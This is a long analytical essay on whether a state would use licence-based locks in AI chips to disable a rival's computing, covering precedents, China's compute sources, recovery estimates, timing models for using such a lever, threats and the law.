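An older case is more troubling because it involves hardware. In the early 1980s the CIA learned which Western technologies the Soviet Union was trying to steal, and arranged for it to get defective versions. Gus Weiss, a White House official who had proposed the operation, later wrote that doctored computer chips had ended up in Soviet military equipment. A more famous story, that sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, is disputed. If Weiss's account is accurate, the United States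 has covertly sabotaged a nuclear-armed rival's computing hardware, though it did so by supplying defective chips rather than by disabling working ones remotely. It would also have been hard for the Soviet Union to complain about chips it believed it had stolen.

The lack of a closer precedent is only weak evidence that nuclear powers hold back from disabling each other's computers, because governments have probably never had a switch like the one in the chip-lock proposals. A covert shutdown might also have stayed secret, especially if the victim mistook it for an ordinary fault.

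Counting the known cases has a similar problem, because cut-offs make news and decisions to leave a service running usually don't. A list of famous cases will therefore make governments look more eager to cut services off than they are. The list can still show that the US government has been willing to withdraw services from partners, from its own companies' customers and from China. The three withdrawals it openly ordered in 2025 and 2026 each ended within six weeks, after the other party had agreed to something. Governments probably find it easier to start a cut-off they can undo, and State A's leaders would expect to be able to restore B's chips.

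### Who in State A would have to agree

A's leader would presumably want to personally approve any shutdown of a major rival's computing. But the American example suggests that the law may require very few other people to agree. The letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through a review by other agencies. It also did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary export licence applications.

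In State A, the foreign ministry, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies are the most likely to see a problem with a shutdown. The foreign ministry would have to explain it to allies. The armed forces might prefer to save the lock for a war, particularly if it will work only once. Intelligence agencies sometimes learn more from a rival's working computers than they would gain by stopping them. A small group that did not consult them could act faster but would know less about the consequences.

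The legal basis for the Anthropic order was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a model a question and reads the answer never receives the underlying technology. An order to stop licensing chips would probably have a stronger legal basis, because a chip licence is a file that a company sends to a customer abroad, and the United States already controls exports of some software keys.

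Challenges from legislators and in the courts might get a rival's chips turned back on, but they would come too late to prevent the shutdown. Six days after the Anthropic letter, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the required interagency and public-notice process (*Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on the eleventh day, and the government withdrew the order on the eighteenth. If State A stopped renewing State B's 30-day licences and A's critics moved at the same speed, B would lose about 15 of its 40 locked units by the day of the lawsuit and 24 by the eighteenth day. These figures assume that expiry dates are evenly spread and that B has no stored licences.

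### Why a lapse is easier to order than a stop

Somebody in A has to decide to send a stop command, whereas expiring licences cut off B's chips unless A keeps renewing them every month, including during the blockade. A's opposition politicians would soon ask why the government was still renewing licences for a rival's AI while the two navies faced each other. The minister responsible might find it harder to defend another renewal than to let the licences run out.

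For almost three years after Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine let Russian gas cross its territory to customers in Europe under a contract signed in 2019. It had several reasons, including the transit fees and its relations with the countries that bought the gas. Ukraine did not break the contract, even in the middle of a war with Russia, but it refused to renew it when it expired at the end of 2024.

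The example also shows that a government may keep supplying an enemy for years if stopping would hurt its friends. If software renewed B's chip licences automatically, A's leaders might not think about them until someone raised the matter. But a lock based on expiring licences still seems more likely to end up being used than one based on a stop command. Researchers prefer licences because they are harder to evade, and may not have intended to make the lock's use more likely.

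### What the company would have to do

A's government would need the chip company's help unless it held the signing key itself. The company might object, but the Anthropic case suggests that objecting wouldn't delay the shutdown much. Anthropic publicly called the order a misunderstanding but complied the same day. Nvidia would probably comply too, even though it has publicly refused to build a kill switch.

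Identifying the right chips could be harder than getting the company to agree. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't tell who was foreign. A chip company would have to know which chips were in B, and resale and smuggling make its records unreliable. Suppose that friendly countries have 400 units of A's locked chips, and that the company's records wrongly list 2 per cent of them as being in B. A would then switch off 8 units in friendly countries, equal to a fifth of the 40 it was targeting. It would also miss any of B's chips that were listed elsewhere. Reliable location checks would reduce both errors, which gives buyers another reason to see tracking as a step towards a lock.

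The company would also have to keep the plan secret until the government was ready. The engineers who run the licensing system would notice an instruction to stop renewing licenses for one country's chips, and some of them might have family there. If B found out a week early, it could request every renewal it was entitled to before the cut-off.

### What it would cost with allies and customers

The June restriction, which lasted less than three weeks and wasn't aimed at allies, gives some idea of how A's allies would react. It left allies' cyber capabilities "stunted", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Asian technology executives used the disruption to advertise their own products. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch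 off overnight.

Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sympathised with the safety concerns behind the June order but told Reuters that the administration had used tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as enemies, which made the State Department's reassurances hard to accept. An ally might well approve of A disabling B's chips and still wonder whether A would disable the ally's own chips in their next trade dispute.

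Customers who complain may still buy from A's companies, because they may have no other source for the best chips. But even a small loss of trust could be expensive, because friendly customers buy far more chips than B does. If they replace a quarter of their 400 units each year, A's companies sell them 100 units a year. B, replacing its 40 locked units at the same rate, would buy 10. If the shutdown led friendly customers to buy a tenth of their chips elsewhere, A's companies would lose 10 units of sales a year, the same as if B stopped buying altogether.

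A's leaders would probably accept those losses if they thought the shutdown might prevent a war. They would be less likely to accept them in a dispute over tariffs, where withdrawing a service for a few weeks would have much of the same effect without using the lock. But most of the losses would fall on chip companies and their customers, who would have little say in the decision.

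## How much a rival would lose, and for how long

For State A, a shutdown would be worth those drawbacks only if it hurt State B badly enough, and for long enough, to affect the crisis. China is the obvious real case to examine, though nobody outside its government knows exactly how much AI computing power it has.

### Where China's AI computing comes from

The newsletter ChinaTalk published the most detailed public count of China's AI computing by source, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in spring 2026. It measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed at simple arithmetic. The total is 2.8 million (with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's AI computing.

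| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share | Could a lock reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | Only future chips sold with a lock |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% | Only future chips made with a lock |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% | No |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% | Doesn't need one, since the provider can close the account |

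The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Chinese designers also report shipments, but their chips may not reach their advertised speeds. Epoch AI, a research group, attaches the same caveat to its finding that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing.

The smuggling figure is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, that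 would be over a million H100s.

Rented computing is the hardest to count. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

A second ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backwards from how much computing China's AI companies seem to need, also came to about 2.8 million. Its author admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian news site ServerNews. Both totals include about 1 million rented units, so the difference is in the number of chips inside China. Six months of growth probably can't explain all of it.

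### How much of it a lock could reach

No one has shown that a lock could disable any of these chips today. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the sales Washington has allowed since December 2025. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so even if Nvidia had put a lock in every one, switching them all off would remove less than 1 per cent of the Institute for Progress's total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

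Locks in smuggled chips would add little to China's losses in a crisis if they had worked as intended in peacetime, because China would have lost most of that computing power long before and adjusted.

Chinese companies' access to rented computing is already shrinking without remote disabling. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia has set its overseas cloud partners a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese business. According to Nanos and colleagues, some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants have reportedly been trying to sell their Nvidia chips since the November rule on remote access, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from China, but Washington could presumably cut those off most easily.

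All of this reduces Washington's leverage, because a lock can only disable chips that China has. For a lock to matter much, Washington would first have to sell China a lot of locked chips, and China would have to buy them.

### State B's losses

State B has done that, and runs 40 of its 100 units on A's locked chips. If A disables all 40, B has 60 left. Suppose B's armed forces need 10 units. B's government can move military work to the remaining chips, so civilian users bear the whole loss and drop from 90 units to 50, a cut of 44 per cent.

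If B can install 5 unlocked units a month, it will be back to 100 in eight months. The table shows how this changes if half the locks fail, or if A also gets foreign data centres to cut off B's 20 rented units. For simplicity, the table treats each loss as immediate, though lapsing licences would spread it over weeks.

| What B loses | Units left | Left for civilians | Recovery at 5 units a month | Recovery at 1 unit a month |
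|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 locked units | 60 | 50 | 8 months | 40 months |
| 20 locked units, because half the locks fail | 80 | 70 | 4 months | 20 months |
| 20 rented units only | 80 | 70 | 4 months | 20 months |
| 20 locked and 20 rented units | 60 | 50 | 8 months | 40 months |
| 40 locked and 20 rented units | 40 | 30 | 12 months | 60 months |

A could therefore do as much damage by cutting off the rented units, which takes no lock, as by using a lock that half fails. Doing both would make up for the lock's partial failure.

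In the basic case, B takes eight months to recover but loses only as much work as all its chips normally do in seven weeks. The shortfall shrinks steadily from 40 units to zero, which adds up to 160 unit-months. If half the locks fail, the shortfall starts half as large and lasts half as long, so B loses only 40 unit-months, or about 12 days' work.

But if B had already planned to add 5 units a month, it would have had 140 by the time it got back to 100. B stays eight months behind that plan until A unlocks the chips, B's engineers break the lock, or B finds a way to build faster.

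### How quickly a real rival could replace the chips

Five units a month is fast, since B would be replacing 60 per cent of its computing in a year. The Institute for Progress forecasts even faster growth for China, to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. However, about 65 per cent of that computing would come from American-designed chips, which the United States would be unlikely to keep supplying during a shutdown.

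China's own output is much lower. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If each B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, Huawei is adding 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents a year. For a country with the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count, that is 0.5 to 1.2 units a month on State B's scale. Other Chinese designers, which supplied just over a fifth of the Chinese-designed computing in that count, would raise the rate a little. At about 1 unit a month, B would need more than three years to replace its 40 locked units, rather than eight months.

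A crisis might slow Huawei further, because its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor), and some of that memory comes from abroad. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory. B could try to smuggle in more chips instead, but Downing reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had already risen to $2.8 million in November, even without a shutdown.

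### What a model of military strikes suggests

Losing chips for three years wouldn't necessarily delay B's best AI by three years. A quantitative model of military strikes on American and Chinese AI computing gives some idea of how the delay depends on the loss.

The model starts with the amount of "effective" computing a country would need to train a superhuman AI. Effective computing is the raw amount multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The model projects when each country would reach the target, then removes some of a country's chips and calculates the delay. It assumes that China has about 9 per cent of the world's AI computing when the strikes come, that more computing also speeds up research into algorithms, and that the victim keeps building data centres as planned.

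Destroying even 90 per cent of a country's existing chips makes little difference, because the chips that arrive in the following years soon far outnumber those lost. Destroying the factories that make advanced chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attacker does it early, before most of the chips that matter are in place. The longest delays come from an attacker that also keeps destroying new data centres as they open. Overall, the modelled delay is roughly one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, no modelled strategy gains more than three years.

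The victim's government can also offset the loss by giving nine-tenths of the surviving computing to the leading AI company, which nearly cancels out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a lighter attack, the leading company can end up with more computing than if nobody had attacked. The same could happen in State B. Suppose its best AI lab had 15 units before the shutdown, and the country has 60 left, with 10 reserved for the armed forces. By taking the computing of all other users, the government could give the lab 50 units, more than triple what it had before. The government could have done this before the crisis, but the shutdown would give it an excuse.

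These results apply only partly to locks. An attacker with missiles would have to hit several dozen sites, while a lock would disable chips wherever they were. But a lock would leave B's buildings, power supply and cooling intact, so B could install unlocked chips in the same halls, and it might get the locked ones working again.

The biggest difference is supply. In the model, a one-off strike has little effect because new chips keep coming, but B would lose its supply from A at the same moment its existing chips were disabled. If most of its new chips came from A, its position would be closer to that of a country whose factories had been bombed. If it made most of its own, the shutdown would probably be a minor setback. The model also assumes that the victim is determined to keep racing. Private investors in B might instead decide that data centres were a bad investment, which would lengthen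 the delay.

### Training, daily services and military operations

A training run is the easiest thing to interrupt, because thousands of chips have to work in step. Engineers save copies of the model as they go, so B would lose only hours or days of finished work. Continuing the run on other chips would be harder. Suppose B's best lab is one month into a three-month run when its 30 units are locked. If the government replaces them with 20 of B's own, the remaining two months of work will take three. The lab will also have to adapt its software to a different kind of chip, which could easily delay it more than the shortage of 10 units.

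Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, is an example of what a Chinese lab could fall back on. Its servers are designed for training big models as well as running them, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put its AI computing at roughly 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. ChinaTalk doubts that China can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems too pessimistic, since a lab can do the whole run inside one foreign data centre and supervise it from home. Chinese limits on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

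Daily AI services would get worse but might not stop. A company that lost half its chips could switch customers to a smaller model, make them wait, or close free accounts. But H100-equivalents may understate the damage, because they measure arithmetic, while running a finished model depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Nvidia designed the H20 with slow arithmetic and fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 at running models. H20s make up about half of China's legally bought computing in the table. If a lock could have disabled chips like these, Chinese users would have noticed more than the figure in H100-equivalents implies.

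Military operations already under way would probably change least. B's navy would still have its ships, plans and trained models, and the chips in missiles and drones aren't data-centre accelerators. The counts above don't show how much of China's AI computing its armed forces use, so the 10 units in the example are an assumption. But if B's forces could use every surviving unit, they would run short only if they needed more than 60, or more than 40 if A also cut off the rented units.

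That assumes B can move the work, which might take a while. If the navy's system for finding ships in satellite images ran on locked chips in a secure building, B couldn't simply send secret data to a commercial cloud. Its analysts might lose the system for a week, and in a naval crisis that week could matter more than the following eight months. A sensible military planner would have put the system on B's own chips from the start.

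### When a few months would matter

Suppose the blockade lasts six weeks. If 30-day licences expire on evenly spread dates, B would be missing all 40 units only for about the last 12 days. Any better models B might have trained the next year would have come too late to affect the war. A might gain nothing militarily, though it would have hurt B's companies and would have something to offer in a settlement.

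The case for remotely disabling a rival's chips is much stronger if the two states are close to a decisive lead in AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI, as central to the American debate over technology controls. If each improvement speeds up the next, a state that starts two months earlier could be far ahead by the time its rival begins.

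But the shutdown might set B back by less than two months. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. A 16-fold gap is four halvings, so each halving corresponds to about 1.6 months of lag. At that rate, falling from 100 units to 60, about three-quarters of a halving, would set B back by about five weeks, and falling to 40 would set it back by about nine.

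This estimate is crude and may well be too low. The institute thinks China has kept up partly through distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). A could make that harder by blocking access to its models, and a state trying to overtake A would have no stronger model to copy. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI increasingly improves through better algorithms and model design as well as computing power. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite export controls.

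Timing is a further problem for supporters of remote disabling. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario in which the United States wins because AI takes off in 2027 or 2028, while the country still has far more chips than China. The group accepts that China will be in a strong position if takeoff doesn't happen until the 2030s. CNAS's development estimate implies that a lock able to withstand attack by a state wouldn't be widespread until about 2032 at the earliest, which is probably too late for an early takeoff. The lock may be ready for a later one, but by then China will have had several more years to build chips that the lock can't disable.

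## Whether the switch can be used only once

State B might get rid of its locked chips over the years even if State A never stopped one. A shutdown would give B a much stronger reason to hurry and would show every other buyer what the lock could do, so A might be able to use it only once. That expectation is reasonable for a secret switch, but less reasonable for a licence that both governments have known about from the start, because B would still need the chips after A had shown it was willing to stop them.

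### What B would do after the first shutdown

Suppose A and B settle the blockade and A signs new licences for all 40 of B's locked units. B's government then has to assume that A will lock them again.

Disconnecting the chips from outside networks might take only a few hours, but it would protect B only from a stop command. B's engineers could also go back to work on the lock itself. If the switch had been secret, they would now know that it exists, and if they recorded what the chips were doing as they stopped, they would have some idea where to look.

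Replacing the chips is the surest solution but the slowest. If B got 1 unlocked unit a month, roughly the pace of China's own chipmakers, it would still have 28 locked units a year later, and A could shut those down again.

Other buyers would take some of the same precautions. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that premature chip-level controls could create openings for foreign suppliers who present themselves as more neutral. The warning concerns policies like the Chip Security Act, which would only track chips. A shutdown would presumably help those suppliers much more.

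If B defeated the switch, A couldn't quickly build another. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) considers 48 traits that other scholars have ascribed to cyber conflict, including that capabilities are short-lived and that attackers can rapidly regenerate them. Rapid regeneration makes sense for software, where an agency that can no longer exploit one flaw can look for another. But a new hardware lock would take years to develop and spread, and B would have to agree to buy chips containing it.

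### A secret switch and a declared licence

A secret switch can be used again if the victim mistakes the damage for an accident. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and went undetected for 17 months. Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, says in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that the attackers made the failures look random and that Iran fired some of its scientists for incompetence. He adds that if centrifuges failed that way again, the Iranians would immediately suspect a cyberattack.

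A could try something similar by making a few of B's chips fail each week. But A couldn't bargain with the damage if B thought it was bad luck, and B probably wouldn't think that if it suddenly lost 40 units. A secret switch that A used openly in a crisis would therefore be nearly useless afterward, at least if it relied on a network connection or on firmware that B could change.

With a declared licence, A has no secret to lose. B read the terms before it bought the chips, so when A refuses to renew, B learns only that A was willing to refuse. A can withhold licences again for as long as B depends on the chips.

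China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010 is a useful comparison. That September a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports, halted them. Japan released the captain within three days, but its supplies did not resume for two months. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, concluded that China had lost the ability to coerce in the same way again, and would have done better to wait for a more important dispute.

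That verdict now looks wrong, because China used rare earths as leverage again in the 2025 dispute over chip-design software. The importers had known about the danger for 15 years, but they still needed China because building new supply was slow and expensive.

American chip controls have also survived repeated use. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Washington was still closing the loophole for rented chips four years after it imposed the first controls. Closing the loophole was worthwhile only because Chinese companies still wanted American chips.

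### A model of when to use it

Axelrod and Iliev reached their verdict on rare earths with a simple mathematical model, which is still useful even though they misjudged how long China's lever would last. Each year, the holder of a "resource", such as a way to exploit a flaw in a rival's computers, sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use it or wait. The model has six quantities:

- **Stakes (*s*)** are what the holder would gain by using the resource this year. The holder knows this year's stakes, but for later years knows only how likely each level is.
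- **The threshold (*T*)** is the lowest level of stakes at which the holder will use the resource.
- **Persistence (*P*)** is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the holder leaves it unused.
- **Stealth (*S*)** is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it now. The name is a little misleading, because a perfectly visible lever has high stealth if the target can't get rid of it.
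- **The discount (*w*)** is how much a gain next year is worth today. If *w* is 0.9, a gain of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now.
- **Value (*V*)** is what the resource is worth to the holder overall, counting all the years in which it might still work.

The value is

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + Pr(*s* < *T*) × *wPV*

where *G*(*T*) is the average gain in the years when the holder uses the resource. The first half of the equation covers those years, when the holder collects the gain and may still have a working resource afterwards. The other half covers the years when the holder waits.

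Axelrod and Iliev find the best threshold by comparing the values that different thresholds produce. There is a shortcut. When the stakes are exactly at the threshold, using the resource and waiting must be equally good, so *T* + *wSV* = *wPV*. Rearranging gives

*T* = *wV*(*P* − *S*)

The right-hand side is the future value the holder expects to lose by using the resource now. The resource is worth using only if this year's stakes are higher than that value.

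To get actual numbers, suppose that the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The holder then uses the resource in a fraction 1 − *T* of years and gains (1 + *T*)/2 on average when it does, which makes the value

*V* = ½(1 − *T*²) / [1 − *wP* + (1 − *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)]

Solving the last two equations together with *w* = 0.9 gives these results:

| Kind of switch | Persistence | Stealth | Threshold | Value |
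|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, likely to last if unused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Secret, likely to stop working soon | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Declared licence | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 1.44 |

**A holder that expects to lose a secret switch soon should use it over a smaller matter.** When persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the threshold for using it falls from 0.49 to 0.15. The holder gains less by saving the switch for a graver crisis, because the switch probably won't work by then.

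The figures for the declared licence assume that State B retires 4 of its 40 units of locked chips a year if A leaves it alone, and 12 a year after a shutdown. A therefore keeps 90 per cent of its lever after a year in the first case and 70 per cent in the second. (The calculation treats keeping 70 per cent of the lever as equivalent to a 70 per cent chance of keeping all of it.) The licence is worth about twice as much as either secret switch, but the threshold for using it is also fairly low, because A gives up little by doing so. A may therefore be tempted to use a repeatable lock in ordinary disputes.

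These thresholds shouldn't be taken literally. A threshold of 0.49 implies using the switch in about half of all years, which is absurd for a shutdown of a major power's computing. Most years bring no serious crisis, and a few bring a terrible one. Axelrod and Iliev use a die to show how such uneven stakes change the threshold. In one version each roll is worth its face value, from 1 to 6, and in the other the values double from 1 up to 32. With persistence at 0.9 and stealth at 0.1, the holder should use the resource on a roll of 4 or more in the first version, but wait for a 5 or 6 in the second. The holder of a switch should likewise wait for a more serious crisis if the worst crises are far worse than the usual ones.

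That also means years without a shutdown shouldn't reassure B much, because A may have a working switch and be saving it for a crisis serious enough to justify using it.

### How long a secret switch might last

It is hard to estimate how long a cyber weapon will keep working, because some last many times longer than others. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that the difference depends partly on the kind of flaw a weapon exploits, how it gets in and what it does once inside. It also depends on who the attacker and defender are.

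*The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, by Smeets for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites RAND's finding that zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the product's maker, last seven years on average. About a quarter last less than 18 months, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. Each year, other people find and publish almost 6 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile, which would put persistence from one year to the next at about 0.94.

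A secret chip switch could fall anywhere in that range. A routine update might accidentally remove a switch in firmware. B can't patch a hidden circuit, so a switch built that way would last as long as the chip. But the trigger command would still have to reach it, and B might disconnect a data centre from outside networks for reasons unrelated to A. B's engineers are also more capable than most defenders and already suspicious. I would guess that a network-triggered switch in a rival's most sensitive data centres has much lower persistence than RAND's average flaw, though nobody has the data to confirm this.

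Smeets also describes how owners respond to these risks. The US National Security Agency had a tool that saved the agency's most valuable exploits for the most important targets and used less valuable ones where the target was likely to notice. But an agency that buys an exploit the seller may also have sold to others has reason to use it quickly, before someone else exposes it.

### What happens as B moves to its own chips

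A declared licence can't be exposed by a leak, but it still becomes less effective as B buys other chips. China has begun this shift without any shutdown. According to Just Security, Beijing has warned publicly about the security of American chips and discouraged the use of some of them through energy-efficiency rules. DeepSeek still trains its models on American chips but is adapting its software to run the finished models on Chinese ones. Huawei is trying to make CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI developers rely on, work with other companies' chips. Chatham House says the view that American chips are a permanent chokepoint is outdated.

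A steady move to domestic chips lowers persistence, the share of the remaining leverage that survives each year. Suppose B retires 10 of its 40 locked units annually. Three-quarters of the leverage survives the first year, two-thirds of the remainder survives the second, half of what is then left survives the third, and none survives the fourth.

Axelrod and Iliev hold persistence constant, but the threshold for using the lock can instead be calculated by working backwards from the final year. Suppose that the benefit of a shutdown is proportional to the number of chips it stops, and that B would remove the lock after one use. When B has 40 locked units, A should use the lock if the stakes are above 0.37. The threshold falls to 0.32 with 30 units left and 0.23 with 20. With 10 left, A should use the lock whatever the stakes, because no locked units will remain the next year.

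### What the model leaves out

That last result is plainly wrong, since no sensible government would stop a rival's chips over a trifle just because it was about to lose the chance. The result comes from assuming that A loses nothing in a shutdown except the lock. Paulson and Griffin make this criticism of the original model in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*. They cite the diplomatic harm after Germany found that its chancellor's phone had been tapped, and warn that ignoring such losses may encourage governments to use cyber weapons "early and often".

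The results change a lot if A also loses trust and trade with each shutdown. The table repeats the calculation with that loss set at 0.2, a fifth of what A would gain by stopping all 40 units in the gravest possible crisis.

| Locked units B has left | Threshold if a shutdown costs A nothing else | Threshold if it also costs A 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
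| 10 | 0 | 0.80 |

When the reaction of allies and customers is included, the threshold barely changes at first and then rises sharply. They would be about as alarmed by a shutdown of 10 units as by one of 40, but A would get only a quarter of the benefit. So the pressure to use the lock before it is lost may last a year or two and then fade, because the lock would no longer be worth using. The figure of 0.2 is invented, and a government that cared less about its allies would have thresholds closer to those in the middle column.

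Paulson and Griffin also think the idea of stakes is too vague to be useful, because politicians tend to treat every dispute as a high-stakes one. Their own model drops the threshold and subtracts losses from gains. If both stay constant or change at a steady rate, the best policy is either to use the weapon at once or never to use it. Gains in a real crisis are less steady, and when Paulson and Griffin let them rise and fall at random, the best moment to use the weapon varied widely.

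Crises also develop from one day to the next, whereas in the original model this year's stakes don't help predict next year's. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that over very short periods the stakes may depend on what has just happened, but they don't explore this. In the second week of a blockade, A's leaders would have a fair idea of whether the fourth week was likely to be worse and, if so, might save the lock for then.

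The largest omission is B's ability to respond, since Axelrod and Iliev leave for future research the case in which each side can exploit the other's weaknesses. If B can hit back at A's own computers or trade, a shutdown is worth less to A than the stakes suggest. B can also influence persistence, and may want to hide its efforts to do so. If A's leaders learned that B would be free of locked chips in two years, they might be more inclined to act before then. B might therefore keep buying some locked chips, and even complain about the price, while it quietly built its own factories. In a crisis, B's fear that A will use the lock early is dangerous even if A does not use it.

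### Threatening to use it

A might prefer to threaten a shutdown without carrying it out, which would preserve both the switch and the goodwill of A's customers. That is hard to do with a secret switch, a difficulty Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) call the cyber commitment problem in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. To make a threat believable, the attacker has to show what it can do, but a target that sees the details can usually fix the weakness. If the attacker withholds them, the threat sounds like a bluff. They compare this to Pearl Harbor, where Japan couldn't use its planned attack as a warning because the United States would have put its fleet on alert and dispersed it.

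Nuclear weapons are the opposite, because a country that learns exactly how many missiles its rival has still can't stop them all. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are far better suited to "winning than warning".

Suppose A tells B that A can stop 40 units with a hidden command. If B believes this, it disconnects the data centres that afternoon. If B doesn't believe it, the threat achieves nothing. A might benefit somewhat from the disconnection, because isolated chips can't serve the public, but it would have lost the use of the switch and only inconvenienced B.

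Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, propose a way around the problem for states that have several weapons. The state privately shows its rival one flaw in the rival's systems, without exploiting it. The rival can fix that flaw but now has to worry about others it hasn't seen. Revealing the flaw also shows resolve, because the state has given up something that took time and money to develop. Since the message is private, the rival can back down without public embarrassment.

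This works less well for chips. Suppose B's locked units came in eight batches of five, each batch with a different hidden switch. A could reveal one switch and still threaten the other 35 units. But if all eight switches need a signal from outside, B can defeat them together by cutting the connection. Neuman and Poznansky recognise that revealing one weapon may ruin others that share a way in, and that the target may misread the message. They don't expect too much from such threats, noting that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a power cut.

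*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) argues that whether to reveal a secret capability depends on how hard it would be to replace and how easily the rival could counter it. A capability that is hard to replace and easy to counter should stay hidden, and a secret stop command fits that description closely. Green and Long also suggest showing a rival that something works while misleading it about how, as the United States apparently did with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. Misleading B would probably be harder, because B has thousands of the chips to take apart, whereas the Soviet Union had no stealth aircraft to examine.

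Others think the commitment problem is exaggerated. Healey (2023) argues in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing* that a revealed capability loses its force gradually. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, took developers two weeks to fix, and nearly a year later about a quarter of downloads were still vulnerable versions. Even elite organisations can need days or weeks to expel an intruder, which may be long enough for a threat to work in a crisis. Healey is right about software that has to stay online, but B's government could unplug its most important chips if it was willing to lose the services that ran on them.

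Gartzke and Lindsay allow an exception that matters more here. If an attacker has put an implant in hardware that is hard to reach, the target may not be able to remove it in time, so the attacker can reveal it to extract concessions. A hardware licence lock is the clearest example, because B can't patch it, escape it by disconnecting, or replace 40 units during a six-week blockade.

A could demonstrate the switch to B by refusing one day's renewals. If the licences expire evenly over 30 days, this would stop about 1.3 units, and A could sign the missing licences the next morning. B would see that the threat was real, and A would reveal nothing that wasn't already in the contract. But B would then have a strong reason to spend the following weeks moving its most important work onto chips that A can't stop.

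## Whether disabling chips counts as an attack in law

If State A refused a day's renewals as a demonstration, State B's lawyers would ask whether A had broken the law and how B could lawfully respond. No treaty mentions locks in chips, and no international court has ruled on a shutdown like this. The lawyers would have to rely on rules that governments developed for armed force and embargoes and have since tried to apply to hacking.

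The classification matters because each more serious category gives B more ways to respond. A state may at any time engage in retorsion, which is an unfriendly act that breaks no rule, such as expelling diplomats. If another state is breaking the law, a state may also take countermeasures to make it stop. These are acts that would normally be illegal, and they may not involve force.

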